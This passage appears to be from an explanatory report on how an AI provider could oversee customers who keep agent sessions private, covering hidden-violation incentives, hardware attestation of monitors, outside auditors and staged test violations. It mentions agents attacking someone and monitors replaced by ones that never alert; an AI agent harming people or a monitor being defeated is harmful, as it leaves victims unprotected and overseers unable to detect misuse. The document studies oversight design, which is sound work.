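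A customer can have strong financial reasons to stay silent. Suppose an honest report would lead the provider to suspend the customer's account, costing the customer $5 million in lost work. If the customer saw only a 5% chance that the provider would find out anyway, staying silent would be cheaper unless getting caught would cost more than $100 million. At a 50% chance, the threshold would fall to $10 million. Many companies will report for other reasons, including honesty and legal advice, but a provider shouldn't have to depend on that.

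Banks face a similar conflict when a profitable customer may be laundering money. The FATF standards require them to report suspicions to the authorities and forbid them from telling the customer. EFS sends the warning to the customer instead, while PSP informs both sides. Warning the customer makes sense when it is a victim of theft, but not when it is the suspect.

### Ways to check the customer's reviews

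Special hardware could help each side trust the monitoring software. With confidential computing, a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. With remote attestation, the chip signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. A customer could allow access to its records only when the fingerprint matched a version it had approved. The provider could use the same fingerprint to check that nobody had replaced the monitor with a program that never raises an alert.

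Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* proposes both techniques as part of a wider design. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, treats this as open research, with unsolved problems that include appeals, incidents and software updates. Each update changes the fingerprint, so customers may have to approve a new detector before it can protect them. The hardware can also be breached. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract protected data from Intel's version. Even if attestation works, it shows only which program ran, not whether the program detects misuse well or whether the customer acts on its alerts.

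Outside auditors could check how well the program works. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI started letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident showed that outsiders can learn a lot this way, but its investigators could read the agents' transcripts. OpenAI can't show auditors the content that a ZDR customer keeps under its own keys, so the auditors would also need that customer's permission to read it.

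The customer could hire its own auditor instead, as it does for its accounts. Each week, an auditor with the right clearance could read 1,000 random sessions on the customer's premises and report only the number of violations. This would replace the random reviews that the provider can no longer do. But the customer would be paying the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

To check whether the customer reports what its reviewers find, the provider would plant staged violations among the customer's sessions, with the agreement of a few senior managers but without telling the reviewers. If the provider staged five violations, a customer that hid half of its violations would have only a 3% chance of reporting all five. If the customer hid one in ten, the provider would need to stage 29 to have a 95% chance that at least one went unreported.

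Some evidence suggests that this works inside AI companies, since Anthropic's five staged transcripts exposed a weakness in its own monitoring. Doing this at a customer would be harder, because the provider can't read the customer's real sessions to make the staged ones look similar. The few managers who know about the tests would also have to keep them secret, even though they might lose access to the model if their colleagues failed.

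A duty to report serious incidents would make the tests somewhat more effective. Existing duties are narrow. OpenAI keeps images of possible child sexual abuse even under ZDR because US law requires it to report them, so customers evidently accept an exception when it is legally required. OpenAI also makes ZDR customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any legally required reporting, but this isn't a general duty to tell OpenAI when an agent has attacked someone.

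The invented provider would have enough review capacity to enforce such a duty with staged violations. Staging 29 per quarter at each of the 203 customers would come to about 450 a week. If checking each result took as long as an ordinary review, the tests would use about an eighth of the 3,800 weekly reviews that those customers no longer receive.
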